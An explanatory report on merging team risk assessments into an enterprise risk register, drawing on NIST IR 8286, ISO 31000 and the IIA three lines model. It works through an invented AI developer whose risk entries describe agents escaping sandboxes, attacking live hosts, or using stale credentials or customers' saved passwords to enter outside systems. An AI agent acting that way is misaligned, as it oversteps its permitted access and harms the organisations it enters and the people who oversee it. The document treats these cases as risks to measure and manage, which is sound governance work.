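# Integrating team-level risk assessments into enterprise risk registers, in AI developers and other organisations

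## Team risk assessments, enterprise registers and how they are meant to connect

The people who run a system or build a product work out what could go wrong with it, while executives and the board keep a much shorter list of risks that could damage the whole organisation. Enterprise risk management (ERM) is the organisation-wide process for identifying, rating, treating and monitoring risks to an organisation's objectives. It should connect these two activities. *Enterprise risk management* (Kamioka and Cronin, 2020), a review of 28 United Nations bodies, describes ERM's purpose as giving the governing body and senior managers a single reference point on the key risks, so that they can agree what to do about them.

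Team risk assessments and the enterprise register are of limited use without each other. A team that sees only its own assessment cannot tell that four other teams have the same problem, and a board that sees only the register cannot tell that one piece of software still has a password that should have been removed months ago.

### Assessments, registers and profiles

The International Organization for Standardization's *Risk management* (2018), better known as ISO 31000, provides the usual starting definition of risk, the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". This includes good effects as well as bad ones, though most registers deal with the bad. A risk assessment is a judgement of what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be.

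Teams often record that judgement on a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood bands along one side and impact bands along the other. On a five-by-five grid, the team picks a band from 1 to 5 for each, and the cell where the two meet gives the rating. Many teams multiply the two numbers to get the rating.

A risk's description matters as much as its rating. In *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Quinn, Chua and colleagues (2025) complain that many organisations record risks too vaguely to analyse, such as "floods". A usable description covers the source of the uncertainty, the conditions that make harm possible, the resources at stake and the likely result. Their example is a hurricane whose storm surge floods the data centre and damages critical file servers, so the business loses revenue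 during the outage.

A team register is the list of such risks that one team keeps, with a rating, an owner and a response for each. The enterprise register lists the risks that need attention at the level of the whole organisation. Leaders select and prioritise the top risks from it to form the enterprise risk profile. The profile deliberately leaves out most risks because executives use it to decide which risks to address, where to spend money and whom to hold responsible.

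### An invented AI developer

For example, a hypothetical AI developer has five teams, all of which run AI agents (programs built on a language model that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser or a command line). Each team has noticed that one of its agents might access a computer system outside the company without authorisation, and each has recorded the risk in its own way.

| Team | What its agents do | The risk in the team's words | The team's rating |
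|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | Write and run code during training | "Sandbox escape through the package mirror" | Likelihood 2, impact 5, on five-point scales |
| Evaluations | Attempt hacking tasks on a test network | "Test agent attacks a live host by mistake" | About 1 run in 2,000; no impact rating |
| Product | Search, book and buy things for users | "Agent calls a service outside its permitted list" | Medium |
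| Internal tools | Fix bugs and look after company servers | "Stale credentials let the agent log in to a supplier" | Amber |
| Customer pilots | Work inside a few customers' networks | "Scope breach at partner site" | Expected loss of $200,000 a year |

A sandbox is a sealed-off computing environment, and a package mirror is a company's own copy of public software libraries. None of the five registers contains the word "unauthorised".

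The company reviews its registers every quarter. It has a board, an internal audit team and a small central risk office, which keeps the enterprise register.

Here is the model training team's full row, with its columns listed vertically. The columns come from Quinn and colleagues' template, and the entries are invented.

| Register column | Entry |
|---|---|
| ID | 7 |
| Priority | High |
| Risk description | During a training run, an agent exploits a flaw in the package mirror, leaves its sandbox, reaches another organisation's server and copies or damages data there |
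| Risk category | Access control |
| Likelihood | 2 of 5 |
| Impact | 5 of 5 |
| Exposure rating | 10 of 25 |
| Response type | Mitigate |
| Response cost | $60,000 |
| Response description | Replace the mirror with a read-only copy that has no route to the internet; raise an alert on any traffic leaving the sandbox |
| Risk owner | Head of training infrastructure |
| Status | Open; replacement due in November |

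"Exposure" is the report's word for likelihood and impact taken together. Both numbers describe the risk before the planned response. After replacing the mirror, the team should rate the risk again, and what remains is the residual risk. Some organisations also record a target for the residual risk, which the actual figure should not exceed.

Much of what the team knows about a risk never enters its row in the register. Quinn and colleagues suggest keeping the register short and putting the assumptions, the people consulted and the detailed plans in a separate, linked risk detail record. This is sensible, but an executive who receives only the row cannot tell whether a likelihood score of 2 is based on months of testing or on someone's guess in a meeting.

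The risk owner is the named person with the accountability and authority to manage the risk. Kamioka and Cronin add that the owner needs the relevant knowledge and resources. The head of training infrastructure qualifies as owner of the package mirror risk. But she has no authority over the product team's agents, and her row in the register has the wrong owner if the underlying problem turns out to lie in something all five teams share.

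### Three routes for risk information

Most guidance describes at greatest length how risk information moves upward. Registers pass from individual systems to the organisations that run them and then to the enterprise level. Staff gather the registers (aggregation), convert them to one format (normalisation) and rank the risks by priority. Kamioka and Cronin found that 18 of the 28 UN bodies they studied had a network of risk focal points, staff in various offices who collect and report risks and train colleagues.

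Team risk assessments give the enterprise register detailed knowledge of how things fail. Nobody outside the training team, for example, would think to worry about the package mirror. But each team looks at its own system, so the registers can miss events that affect several systems at once. Quinn and colleagues give the example of a register with one row for a website outage and another for a customer help desk outage, which may need a third row for both happening together. At the invented developer, none of the five rows covers the possibility that one faulty network rule lets agents from all five teams out in the same week.

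Leaders send information the other way by setting objectives, budgets and the risk appetite, which is the amount and type of risk the organisation is willing to take in pursuit of those objectives. A risk tolerance turns that appetite into a specific limit for one activity. In the NIST report's example, the appetite is that email should be available for the large majority of the day, and the tolerance is that it must not go down for more than five minutes during core hours. The developer's board might accept that agents often fail at their tasks, but tolerate almost no risk that they enter systems without permission. A matching tolerance would be that two named people must approve any open internet connection for an agent with a command line.

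Leaders can also identify risks themselves, by starting from the functions the organisation cannot do without and asking what might jeopardise them. They are better placed than any team to judge how much a loss would harm the company. A product team knows what it spent on a design, but Quinn and colleagues advise asking senior people how much its theft would damage future revenue, share price and reputation. Leaders lack the engineering knowledge, however, so the board could approve that tolerance for command-line agents without learning that a package mirror exists.

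Staff who receive a tolerance statement from leaders have to interpret it for their own systems, and teams may disagree about what counts as, for example, an open internet connection. Quinn and colleagues therefore want tolerances to have measurable boundaries where possible, with indicators that warn when a team is getting close to one. When leaders get the registers back, they can see whether the limits were realistic, change them if necessary, and send the new ones down.

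Both of these routes run on a regular cycle. An emerging risk is one that is new, or is changing too fast for that cycle to have rated it well. One of ISO 31000's principles is that risks can emerge, change or disappear as circumstances change, and that an organisation should respond in good time. ISO's *Risk management* (2023), a draft with the same main title, sets out separate guidelines for emerging risk. Kamioka and Cronin, writing in the first year of COVID-19, used the pandemic as an example of a fast-moving, unpredictable risk and argued that organisations with more agile processes have an advantage in managing such risks. Their argument is reasonable, but they present it as a lesson from the pandemic and did not measure the advantage.

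So organisations need channels that connect teams directly to each other or to top executives. Suppose an engineer on the evaluations team sees an agent get around a network filter that the other four teams also use, and the next quarterly review is seven weeks away. The engineer needs to warn those teams the same day and reach an executive who can switch the agents off.

These channels quickly pick up risks that are not yet in any register, but they make it hard to compare risks. Urgent reports arrive one at a time, usually with no rating on a common scale, and the most insistent person may not have the biggest problem. Someone also has to enter the risk in a register afterwards, or the company will deal with the immediate problem with the agent and forget about the filter.

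### The three lines model

The standard account of who does what in running these routes is the three lines model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), an international professional association. The IIA (2020) issued it as an update of the older "three lines of defence". On 8 July 2026, the IIA replaced the 2020 paper with new official statements, which it collects in The IIA's *Statements of Position*. In a summary for an accounting firm, *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, Mims (2026) reports that the revision keeps the core structure and covers accountability, independence and coordination more fully.

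The first line is the people who deliver the organisation's products and services, and they own the risks that come with that work. At the invented developer, these are the five teams. The second line, which includes the central risk office, provides expertise and support, and monitors and challenges what the first line does. The third line, internal audit, gives independent assurance that the arrangement works. The governing body, usually a board, sits above all three lines, sets the risk appetite and oversees how management handles risk.

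In the 2020 paper, the IIA said that the lines are roles that all operate at the same time, and that one team or even one person can hold more than one. It rejected reading them as an organisation chart or as a series of barriers that a problem must get through in turn. For example, the developer's evaluations team does first-line work when it runs hacking agents on its test network, because it owns the risk those agents create. It does second-line work when it tests a model that the training team built and tells that team the model is unsafe. The evaluations team can legitimately hold both roles, but someone else, presumably the central risk office, then has to challenge the team's own entry.

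The first line remains responsible for its risks even when the second line is involved. Kamioka and Cronin make the same point about UN risk officers, who coordinate while line managers remain responsible. IIA UK, the institute's British affiliate, says the second line should help risk owners report risk information up and down the organisation. Second-line staff are also more likely to notice when several differently worded register entries describe one event, because they are somewhat removed from daily operations. Mims lists spotting patterns and emerging risks among the reasons for that separation.

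Reporting lines determine whether bad news can reach the board when an executive is reluctant to pass it on. According to the IIA, the second line is never fully independent of management, but a chief risk officer may still report directly to the board, and the law requires this kind of arrangement in some regulated financial institutions. The head of internal audit reports primarily to the board and can meet it without managers present. To protect their independence, auditors do not give assurance on any activity they run or have recently run.

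Most organisations seem to be still at an early stage in getting the lines to work together. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026), a newsletter for boards, cites a Wolters Kluwer survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals. It found that 60% of organisations had not started adopting a framework that joins up the assurance work of their different functions, or were in the early stages, and only 9% had a mature one. Wolters Kluwer sells software to risk, audit and compliance departments and has an interest in finding a gap, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

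### What the main standards ask for

Three sets of guidance come up again and again in this field, and they differ mainly in how far they go into the mechanics.

Under ISO 31000, leaders should establish and communicate the amount and type of risk the organisation may take, and assign authority and accountability for risk at every level. A third edition of the standard will replace the 2018 text; ISO closed the comment period on the committee draft on 1 March 2026.

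The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations (COSO), whose guidance both companies and public bodies use, published its current ERM framework in 2017. According to Quinn and colleagues, COSO asks organisations to build risk management into how they set and carry out strategy, and to manage risks to that strategy in relation to a risk appetite set by their most senior leaders.

The NIST IR 8286 series is the most concrete of the three. In it, NIST asks for a risk register for every high-value system and every organisation within an enterprise, and asks the levels above to gather, convert, analyse and prioritise what those registers contain. NIST revised the main report in December 2025, and companion reports explain the steps in more detail. IR 8286A covers risk scenarios and how to estimate likelihood and impact, IR 8286B priorities and responses, and IR 8286D how to analyse the effect of a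 loss on the business. IR 8286C, *Staging Cybersecurity Risks for Enterprise Risk Management and Governance Oversight* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025), deals most directly with connecting the levels. It describes how to combine registers from across an enterprise into one enterprise register and then into a risk profile. The series deals with cybersecurity, and its worked examples are outages, thefts and floods. NIST intends the approach for enterprises of every kind, but an AI developer that adopts it will have to write its own entries for agents that act outside their permissions.

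## Putting team assessments into a common form

The risk office at the invented developer cannot rank the five teams' entries as they stand, because nobody can tell whether "Medium" is worse than "Amber", or how either compares with an expected loss of $200,000 a year.

NIST IR 8286C (Quinn et al.) gives a procedure for fixing this. Staff gather the registers, convert them to one format and then analyse the result. The analysis includes removing entries that are not risks, merging duplicates and finding out why teams treat the same risk differently.

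### Collecting the registers

The simplest way to collect the risks is to copy every row into one spreadsheet. Each row needs a new identifier, because all five teams may have a risk number 7. Quinn and colleagues let the organisation choose the numbering method but require that it show where the risk came from. In their example, risk 1 in System A's register becomes A-1. At the developer, row 7 in the model training team's register becomes MT-7.

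If the training team sorts its register and renumbers the rows, the identifier MT-7 will refer to a different risk, so teams should never reuse a number, even after they close a risk. In a larger company, where divisions collect the registers before headquarters does, the identifier has to stay the same at both stages.

By the time the risk office collects the registers, the evaluations team has tested a newer model and rewritten its row. The row now reports that the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the company's safety framework (its published policy on severe risks from its models) calls for stronger safeguards. The old figure of 1 run in 2,000 has moved to the team's notes. The office now has this:

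| Identifier | Entry as received | Rating as received | Response as received |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-7 (model training) | "Sandbox escape through the package mirror" | Likelihood 2, impact 5 | Mitigate |
| EV-3 (evaluations) | "Model can break into a live server unaided" | Threshold reached | Blank |
| PR-12 (product) | "Agent calls a service outside its permitted list" | Medium, on a three-level scale | Accept |
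| IT-4 (internal tools) | "Stale credentials let the agent log in to a supplier" | Amber | Mitigate |
| CP-9 (customer pilots) | "Scope breach at partner site" | Expected loss of $200,000 a year | Transfer (insurance) |

### Converting columns and scales

The office needs a template before anyone converts the teams' assessments. Quinn and colleagues say its columns should be unambiguous and, where possible, accept only a fixed list of values. The developer's template has columns for the likelihood of an event over the next twelve months, with existing safeguards in place, and the cost to the company if it happens.

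| Band | Likelihood in the next 12 months | Cost if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1% | Under $10,000 |
| 2 | 1% to 5% | $10,000 to $100,000 |
| 3 | 5% to 20% | $100,000 to $1 million |
| 4 | 20% to 50% | $1 million to $10 million |
| 5 | Over 50% | Over $10 million |

Dissimilar risks, such as losing staff and recovering from a disaster, are hard to compare, as Quinn and colleagues acknowledge in the main report of the series. A common way around this is to express every risk in dollars. The drawback is that if an AI developer's agent damages another organisation's server, the harm to that organisation counts only as far as the developer ends up paying for it.

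IR 8286C lists seven conversion techniques. The easiest is renaming a column that holds the same information under a different name. But two columns can also share a name and hold different information. The training team's "likelihood" is for a single training run, and a 2 on its scale means a chance of about 3%. The team plans four runs this year, which raises the chance to about 11% over the year, so its 2 becomes a 3 on the template. Both scales have five levels, so someone who copied the 2 across would have had no reason to suspect a mistake.

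Aligning the vocabulary deals with this kind of mismatch. Staff agree what the terms mean, including whether a rating is a rank on a scale or an estimate of probability and cost. They also need to agree which safeguards a rating takes into account. If one team rates its risk as though it had no safeguards and another counts the ones it has, a 3 from one team isn't the same as a 3 from the other. But alignment can lose the teams' precise wording. If "sandbox escape" becomes "unauthorised access", an engineer can no longer tell from the wording where to look.

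When a team's register lacks a column that the template has, staff can fill the gap with a default value. Quinn and colleagues' examples include "N/A", "0", "Null" and "None", some of which are dangerous. EV-3 has no impact rating, and if the office enters 0, any formula that multiplies likelihood by impact will give 0 and the spreadsheet will sort the row to the bottom. "None" is little better, since an executive could reasonably read it as "no impact". The default should be "not assessed", with a date and the name of the person who will do the assessment.

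Value mapping replaces one set of values with another. In NIST's example, the high, medium and low values in a priority column become 1, 2 and 3. That works for a priority list, but the highest number is the worst on the developer's scales, so staff who reuse the mapping there will reverse the ratings.

Mapping "high" to 3 would at least get the order right, but it adds no information about size, because a 3 is not three times as bad as a 1. On the developer's cost scale, for instance, a typical band 4 loss is about a hundred times a typical band 2 loss.

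Mapping is harder still when the scales have different numbers of levels. The product team's "Medium" could be a 2, a 3 or a 4, and the template requires two ratings, not one. Choosing the middle of both scales would give 3 and 3, but when the office asks, the product team estimates a 30% chance and a cost of about $50,000, which translate to 4 and 2. The internal tools team's "Amber" can't be mapped to a rating at all, because the team uses its colours to track repairs, and amber means that the fix is late. The team has to rate the risk from scratch, and it arrives at 3 and 3.

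Column expansion copies the contents of one column into several, and column collapse does the reverse. Expansion works if a single "exposure" cell contains both a likelihood and an impact, but not if it contains only their product, like the customer pilots team's $200,000. That figure could mean a 40% chance of losing $500,000 (likelihood 4 and impact 3 on the template) or a 4% chance of losing $5 million (likelihood 2 and impact 4). The team has to say which, and in this case it is the 4% chance of losing $5 million.

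Quinn and colleagues describe multiplying likelihood by impact to fill a single exposure column. On a five-by-five grid, this turns 25 cells into only 14 different scores. An unlikely but ruinous event scores 10 (2 times 5), and so does one that is more likely than not but costs under $100,000 (5 times 2). A later reader can't recover the original pair from the 10, so the register should keep both numbers even if it also shows the product.

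Column omission drops columns that the next level doesn't need. If the evaluations team's column for the version of the model it tested were dropped, nobody outside the team could see that the figure of 1 in 2,000 came from the previous model. Quinn and colleagues say that any manager should still be able to see the raw information in each register, and a link from the converted row to the original is enough for that. They also recommend writing down the conversion rules so that staff apply them consistently.

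### Why a capability result is not yet a risk rating

EV-3 needs more work than the other four entries. "The model can break into a live server unaided" describes what happened when the team set the model that task and gave it the tools. This isn't a likelihood, because it doesn't estimate how often anyone will set such a task or how often an agent will attempt one by mistake. It also isn't an impact, because it doesn't specify whose server it would be or what the agent would do there.

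NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025) divides a risk description into four parts: the asset, threat, weakness and consequence. NIST did not design them for capability tests, but they make the gaps in EV-3 easy to see. EV-3 records what the model can do, which is part of the threat, but does not identify an asset, weakness or consequence.

To fill them in, the evaluations team has to establish who would use the ability, through which route and against which safeguards. Each possible answer is a separate risk. A customer could deliberately use the product to attack someone, and the safeguards would be the model's refusals and the company's account checks. A thief could steal the model and run it elsewhere, where neither safeguard would help. Or the team's own test agent could attack the wrong machine through the test network's internet connection. Only this last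 risk belongs with the other teams' entries, and the other two need their own rows.

The team can now work out a rating for the test agent. The previous model attacked a live machine by mistake in about 1 run in 2,000, and the team does about 2,000 runs a year, so it should expect roughly one such mistake a year. Staff watch the runs and can cut the connection, and they were fast enough in nine of ten rehearsals. That leaves roughly a 10% chance of a break-in over the year, which is band 3. The team estimates the cost of a break-in at about $2 million, which is band 4.

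This estimate is weak because it is based on only ten rehearsals, and the new model may make the mistake more often than the old one did, or get in faster when it does. The office should mark the 3 as provisional until the team has repeated the count with the new model. The estimate is still far more useful than "threshold reached", because someone can check each step and disagree with it.

A result of "threshold not reached" doesn't mean that the likelihood is zero, so a team shouldn't delete the risk's row because of it. The agent in IT-4, for example, only needs to find a password that still works, which takes no hacking ability.

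### Removing entries that are not risks

The five registers contain other rows that look like risks but aren't. Quinn and colleagues list threats, vulnerabilities, methods, exploits and audit or assessment findings as entries to remove after talking with the register's owner. Suppose the internal tools team also has a row that reads "14 service accounts have no expiry date", which is an audit finding. Another team's row might just read "Prompt injection", which is the method of hiding instructions in text that an agent will read. Both rows leave out what would happen to the company.

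The conversation matters because such a row often describes part of a real risk. The 14 accounts are why stale credentials are a problem, so the office should attach the finding to IT-4 as evidence. In IR 8286A, NIST warns that minor audit findings can spread through several systems and add up to a larger risk if nobody deals with them. If staff just delete findings from each register, they won't notice when five teams have the same one.

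### Merging duplicates

Quinn and colleagues suggest sorting the rows by risk category first, assuming the categories will be few and consistent. They expect some manual adjustment afterwards, because different owners describe the same scenario differently. The developer has no shared categories yet, so someone has to read all the rows.

Quinn and colleagues also show, perhaps unintentionally, how merging can go wrong. In their example, three parts of a business unit list the theft of internal business documents, patient health records and employees' financial information as risks. The unit's risk manager merges these into one risk, in which an outsider uses malicious code to steal "sensitive business-related documents". Quinn and colleagues say that the entry must describe the type of information, because each type may have a different likelihood and impact, but their merged sentence doesn't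 do this, and a reader would be unlikely to guess that it covers patient records.

Entries can reasonably be merged if one description covers them all without hiding a difference that would change the rating or the response. The developer's five entries all describe an agent entering another organisation's system without permission, but they differ in how the agent gets in, so the merged entry should list the routes.

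PR-12 only partly fits, because the product team uses it both for agents that call a public service nobody has approved and for agents that use a customer's saved password on a site the customer never mentioned. Only the use of saved passwords is unauthorised access, and the team confirms that its estimates were for that use. The office merges that part and leaves the rest in the team's register.

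### Recording different treatments

The teams have also chosen different responses to what is now one risk. Quinn and colleagues don't consider this a fault in itself, because circumstances differ, but they want someone to find out why. At the developer, the product team accepted its risk because it wrongly believed that the staff who watch the evaluations team's runs also watch its own agents. Nobody would have discovered this mistake from either register alone.

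Some differences are only in wording. The training team's "Mitigate" refers to a new package mirror that arrives in November, and until then the company remains exposed to the risk. NIST's *Prioritizing Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) counts a risk as implicitly accepted if the team cannot treat it within the reporting period. EV-3's blank response also counts as acceptance, because NIST does not allow "ignore" as a choice and regards ignoring a risk as passively accepting it. NIST adds that many cybersecurity incidents became notorious because senior leaders did not know that lower levels of management were accepting serious risks.

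IR 8286C gives two ways to record a real difference in how teams respond to the same risk. If two system owners mitigate a risk and one accepts it, the combined register can have one row for each response, with a count of the owners who chose it, or a single row that lists both responses. Separate rows make an acceptance hard to miss, but they also make one risk look like several. A single row avoids that, but each response in it needs its source's identifier so that the board can see who accepted the risk.

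The developer chooses the single row:

| Register column | Enterprise entry |
|---|---|
| ID | E-1 |
| Risk description | An AI agent run by the company enters another organisation's computer system without authorisation and copies, changes or damages data there; the company pays for the investigation, repairs and claims |
| Risk category | Unauthorised access by agents |
| Sources and routes | MT-7: package mirror; EV-3: test network's internet connection; PR-12: customers' saved passwords; IT-4: stale supplier credentials; CP-9: access to a partner's network |
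| Likelihood and impact, by source | MT-7: 3 and 5; EV-3: 3 (provisional) and 4; PR-12: 4 and 2; IT-4: 3 and 3; CP-9: 2 and 4 |
| Combined rating | Not yet assessed |
| Response, by source | MT-7: mitigate, accepted until November; EV-3: none chosen; PR-12: accept, under review; IT-4: mitigate, late; CP-9: transfer |
| Response cost | MT-7: $60,000; IT-4: $10,000; CP-9: $15,000 a year |
| Risk owner | Not yet assigned |
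| Status | Open |

The combined rating is blank because five likelihoods can't simply be added or averaged, and the owner is blank because no team lead has authority over all five routes. For the cost, Quinn and colleagues allow either a weighted average or a total, but neither would make sense here until someone converts the two one-off payments and the annual insurance premium to a common basis.

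### One template, or a translation for each team

Most of this work would be unnecessary if every team had used the same template from the start. Quinn and colleagues favour that approach. They describe the untidy data that early adopters collect as "ragged", and say that organisations which set their risk strategy from the top avoid the inefficiency of cleaning it up. The case for a shared template is strong, because nobody has to maintain mapping tables and the office can compare this quarter's ratings with last quarter's. NIST publishes its template in spreadsheet and machine-readable formats, so software can do the copying. But Quinn and colleagues don't measure how much time a single template saves or how many errors it prevents.

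The argument for letting teams keep their own formats is that each format suits the team's work. A failure rate per run is the right measure for people who run tests, and a dollar figure is the right one for people who negotiate contracts with customers. If the company makes the evaluations team score everything from 1 to 5, the team will probably do so with little thought and keep its real records somewhere else. The register would then contain less information than before, even if it looked tidy.

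Translating an assessment can lose information, even between two official formats. US federal agencies keep plans of action and milestones, which list planned fixes for known weaknesses. In IR 8286B, NIST notes that an agency using such a plan in place of a risk register would leave out opportunities, which federal risk profiles must include. Translation also requires people who understand both formats. At the developer, the office learned what "Amber" meant only because it asked, and it would need to ask again whenever a team changed its register.

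A company can standardise some columns of the risk register and leave others to its teams. In IR 8286A, NIST wants a few things set centrally, including the risk categories, the assessment methods and scales, the way to value assets and the frequency of reporting. It leaves many other details to the organisations within the enterprise. It also advises enterprises new to this to start with a limited number of top risks.

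The developer would probably do best to require a small set of columns, which each team fills in next to its own. These would include a four-part description, a likelihood with its time period, an impact with its unit, and the current response. Two teams could still read the same scale differently, so the office would have to keep asking questions. But the evaluations team would keep its 1 in 2,000 estimate and its model version, and the people who know how the figures were produced would convert them into a rating.

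## Combining the ratings of several teams

The merged entry in the invented developer's register still has no combined rating. It contains five pairs of band numbers, one from each team, which the risk office has to turn into a single statement about the company.

### What a band number can support

Band numbers are ranks, so staff can sort risks by them, but their sum, average or product has no fixed meaning. A guest article on Wolters Kluwer's website compares multiplying them to claiming that 70 degrees is twice as hot as 35.

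Many companies multiply likelihood by impact anyway, and the ranking they get depends on an arbitrary choice. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), a petroleum engineering magazine's summary of a paper by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, describes their review of 30 oil and gas papers that recommend matrices and use them. In 25 of the papers a higher score means a worse risk, and in the other five a lower score does. Either convention seems fine until someone multiplies. Here are the developer's five entries under both:

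| Entry | Likelihood × impact, 5 is worst | Place | Likelihood × impact, 1 is worst | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-7 (model training) | 3 × 5 = 15 | 1st | 3 × 1 = 3 | 1st |
| EV-3 (evaluations) | 3 × 4 = 12 | 2nd | 3 × 2 = 6 | 2nd |
| IT-4 (internal tools) | 3 × 3 = 9 | 3rd | 3 × 3 = 9 | 5th |
| PR-12 (product) | 4 × 2 = 8 | Joint 4th | 2 × 4 = 8 | Joint 3rd |
| CP-9 (customer pilots) | 2 × 4 = 8 | Joint 4th | 4 × 2 = 8 | Joint 3rd |

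The internal tools team's stale credentials come third under one convention and last under the other, although nobody has changed an estimate.

Actual probabilities and costs allow more arithmetic, because they are on ratio scales, where zero means none and 4 is twice 2. Pickering and Cowley (2010), in *Risk matrices*, accept multiplication on such scales. A probability times a cost gives the expected loss, which is the average yearly cost over many similar years. Expected losses can be added across teams, even when the risks are related. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* lists an expected rate of loss, such as £45,000 a year, as one of the things a matrix cell can contain, and a company could add up such cells, at least roughly.

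### The criticism of risk matrices

In the best-known critique, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) examined the mathematics of matrices and found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. One reason is that very different risks can get the same rating, which he calls range compression. On the developer's template, a risk rated 3 and 3 could have an expected loss of $5,000 a year (5% of $100,000) or $200,000 (20% of $1 million). The problem is worse in the top band, which has no upper limit. JPT describes a matrix whose highest category starts at $20 million, so a $20 million loss and a $50 billion oil spill fall in the same category.

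A matrix can also put two risks in the wrong order. Suppose a company splits likelihood at 5% and cost at $10 million, and calls a risk low if it is under both lines and medium if it is over one. A 4.9% chance of losing $9.9 million is then low, and a 6% chance of losing $1 million is medium. But the expected loss is about $490,000 for the first and $60,000 for the second, so the company would give priority to the risk with about one-eighth the expected loss. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox in which a US military standard ranks two fuel leaks in the wrong order in the same way.

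How often this happens depends on the risks. Cox claims that matrices can do worse than random choice when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that worse events are rarer. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain his argument with a two-by-two matrix in which frequency equals a constant minus severity. Suppose the constant is 0.75 and both scales run from 0 to 1, split at 0.5. A hazard with severity 0.4 has frequency 0.35, so it is below both splits and rates low, and its risk (frequency times severity) is 0.14. A hazard with severity 0.6 has frequency 0.15, so it rates medium, but its risk is only 0.09. In this example, every medium hazard is a smaller risk than every low one, so using the matrix to pick the larger risk from a low and a medium hazard would always give the wrong answer, while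 tossing a coin would be right half the time.

Vatanpour and colleagues expect this negative correlation to be common, because organisations work hardest at preventing their worst accidents. That seems right for AI developers too, at least for the harms they have thought of.

Careful design can prevent some errors. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post, explains Cox's theorem on when a matrix's ranking will agree with the underlying numbers. One consequence is that a matrix needs another colour between red and green if red is to be reliably worse, because two nearly identical risks can fall on either side of a shared border. According to JPT, most of the papers that Thomas and colleagues reviewed coloured their cells inconsistently, and some had red cells that were less risky than yellow ones. Thomas and colleagues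 also moved the boundaries between bands and found that a small change could reorder the risks considerably.

Even a well-designed matrix leaves out how much a response would cost and how much it would reduce the risk. Cox argues that the matrix's categories therefore can't guide spending. Fixing the developer's stale credentials costs $10,000 and fixing its package mirror costs $60,000, but the company can't tell from their positions on the matrix which is the better use of its money.

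### How far the defence goes

Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's concern on real data. They plotted 12 infection hazards from blood transfusions in Canada between 1987 and 1996, ranging from HIV to viruses that rarely harm anyone. Their matrix used logarithmic scales, where each band is ten times the one before. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), the condition Cox had warned about. There was range compression, as the largest risk rated low was a thousand times the smallest risk rated low. But every risk rated medium was larger than every risk rated low.

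A reversal appeared only after they added four hazards generated from a curve fitted to the data. Two of these rated medium with calculated risks of 0.21 and 0.5, while a real virus with a risk of at least 3 rated low. So Cox's problem can arise with realistic numbers, but it didn't arise among the real hazards alone. The test was small, and its severity figures were judgements on a scale from 10 to 100,000, so it can't show how often company matrices misrank risks.

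Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that organisations should keep using matrices, but only to inform decisions. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, says that matrices keep workshops on track and promote robust discussion, which is sometimes more useful than the rating itself. Standards Malaysia's *MS IEC 31010* (2021), the Malaysian edition of an international standard on risk assessment techniques, recommends matrices for screening a long list of risks, for example to pick the ones that need to go to a higher level of management. It also says they are useful where there is too little data for a better technique.

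Thomas and colleagues found no published study showing that risk matrices improve decisions, and they think the burden of proof is on those who recommend them. But their paper and Cox's are about flaws in the tool, and neither compares the decisions of companies that use matrices with those of companies that don't.

The defence of risk matrices is fairly convincing for a team that wants to discuss its own risks and separate the serious from the trivial, but it doesn't help anyone combine ratings. Standards Malaysia states that matrix ratings cannot be directly aggregated, because nobody can say how many low risks are equivalent to a medium one. The risk office has to go back to the probabilities to work that out.

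### The chance of at least one incident

By the following spring, the developer's teams have fixed their most obvious problems. The training team has its read-only package mirror, the product team has blocked agents from using saved passwords without asking, the internal tools team has removed its stale credentials, and the customer pilots team has narrowed its agents' access. The evaluations team has repeated its count with the new model and got the same answer as before. The teams now estimate the chance that one of their agents will enter another organisation's system without authorisation in the next year, along with the cost:

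| Team | Yearly chance | Cost if it happens | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | 2% | $12 million | $240,000 |
| Evaluations | 10% | $2 million | $200,000 |
| Product | 2% | $50,000 | $1,000 |
| Internal tools | 2% | $500,000 | $10,000 |
| Customer pilots | 1% | $5 million | $50,000 |

The expected losses add up to $501,000 a year. The chance that at least one team has an incident is harder to work out, because it depends on how often different teams' incidents happen in the same year.

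If the five estimates are right, the chance that at least one team has an incident in a given year is between 10% and 17%, however the teams' risks are related. It would be 10%, the evaluations team's own figure, if the other teams only had incidents in years when the evaluations team had one too. It would be 17%, the sum of the five figures, if no two teams ever had an incident in the same year.

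If the incidents are independent, so that one team's bad luck has no bearing on another's, the office can calculate the chance that nobody has one and subtract it from 1:

1 − (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.90) = 0.161, or 16.1%

Suppose the developer's board rates a likelihood under 5% as low, 5% to 15% as medium and anything above that as high. Four of the five teams have a low likelihood and one has a medium, but their combined likelihood is high. An executive who read only the five ratings would have no reason to expect this.

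Splitting a risk into narrower ones can also lower its rating, which is a problem if teams have a reason to want low ratings. A team with a 16% risk could describe it as five narrower risks and have no high ratings. Standards Malaysia warns that identifying risks in more detail produces more scenarios, each with a lower likelihood. It wants organisations to decide how to group scenarios before ranking them.

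### Testing NIST's three-point estimate

Quinn and colleagues suggest a different calculation for the combined register, such as a three-point estimate, which uses the lowest figure from the teams as the best case, the highest as the worst case and the mean of the others as the most likely. For the developer, the best case is 1%, the most likely is 2% and the worst case is 10%.

They don't specify how to turn the three points into one number. A common method is the PERT formula from project planning, which counts the middle value four times:

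(1% + 4 × 2% + 10%) ÷ 6 = 3.2%

This can't be the chance of at least one incident, since the evaluations team's chance alone is 10%. A plain average of the three points gives 4.3%, which is also too low. On the board's scale, the company's risk would be low, even though one of its five teams has a medium risk.

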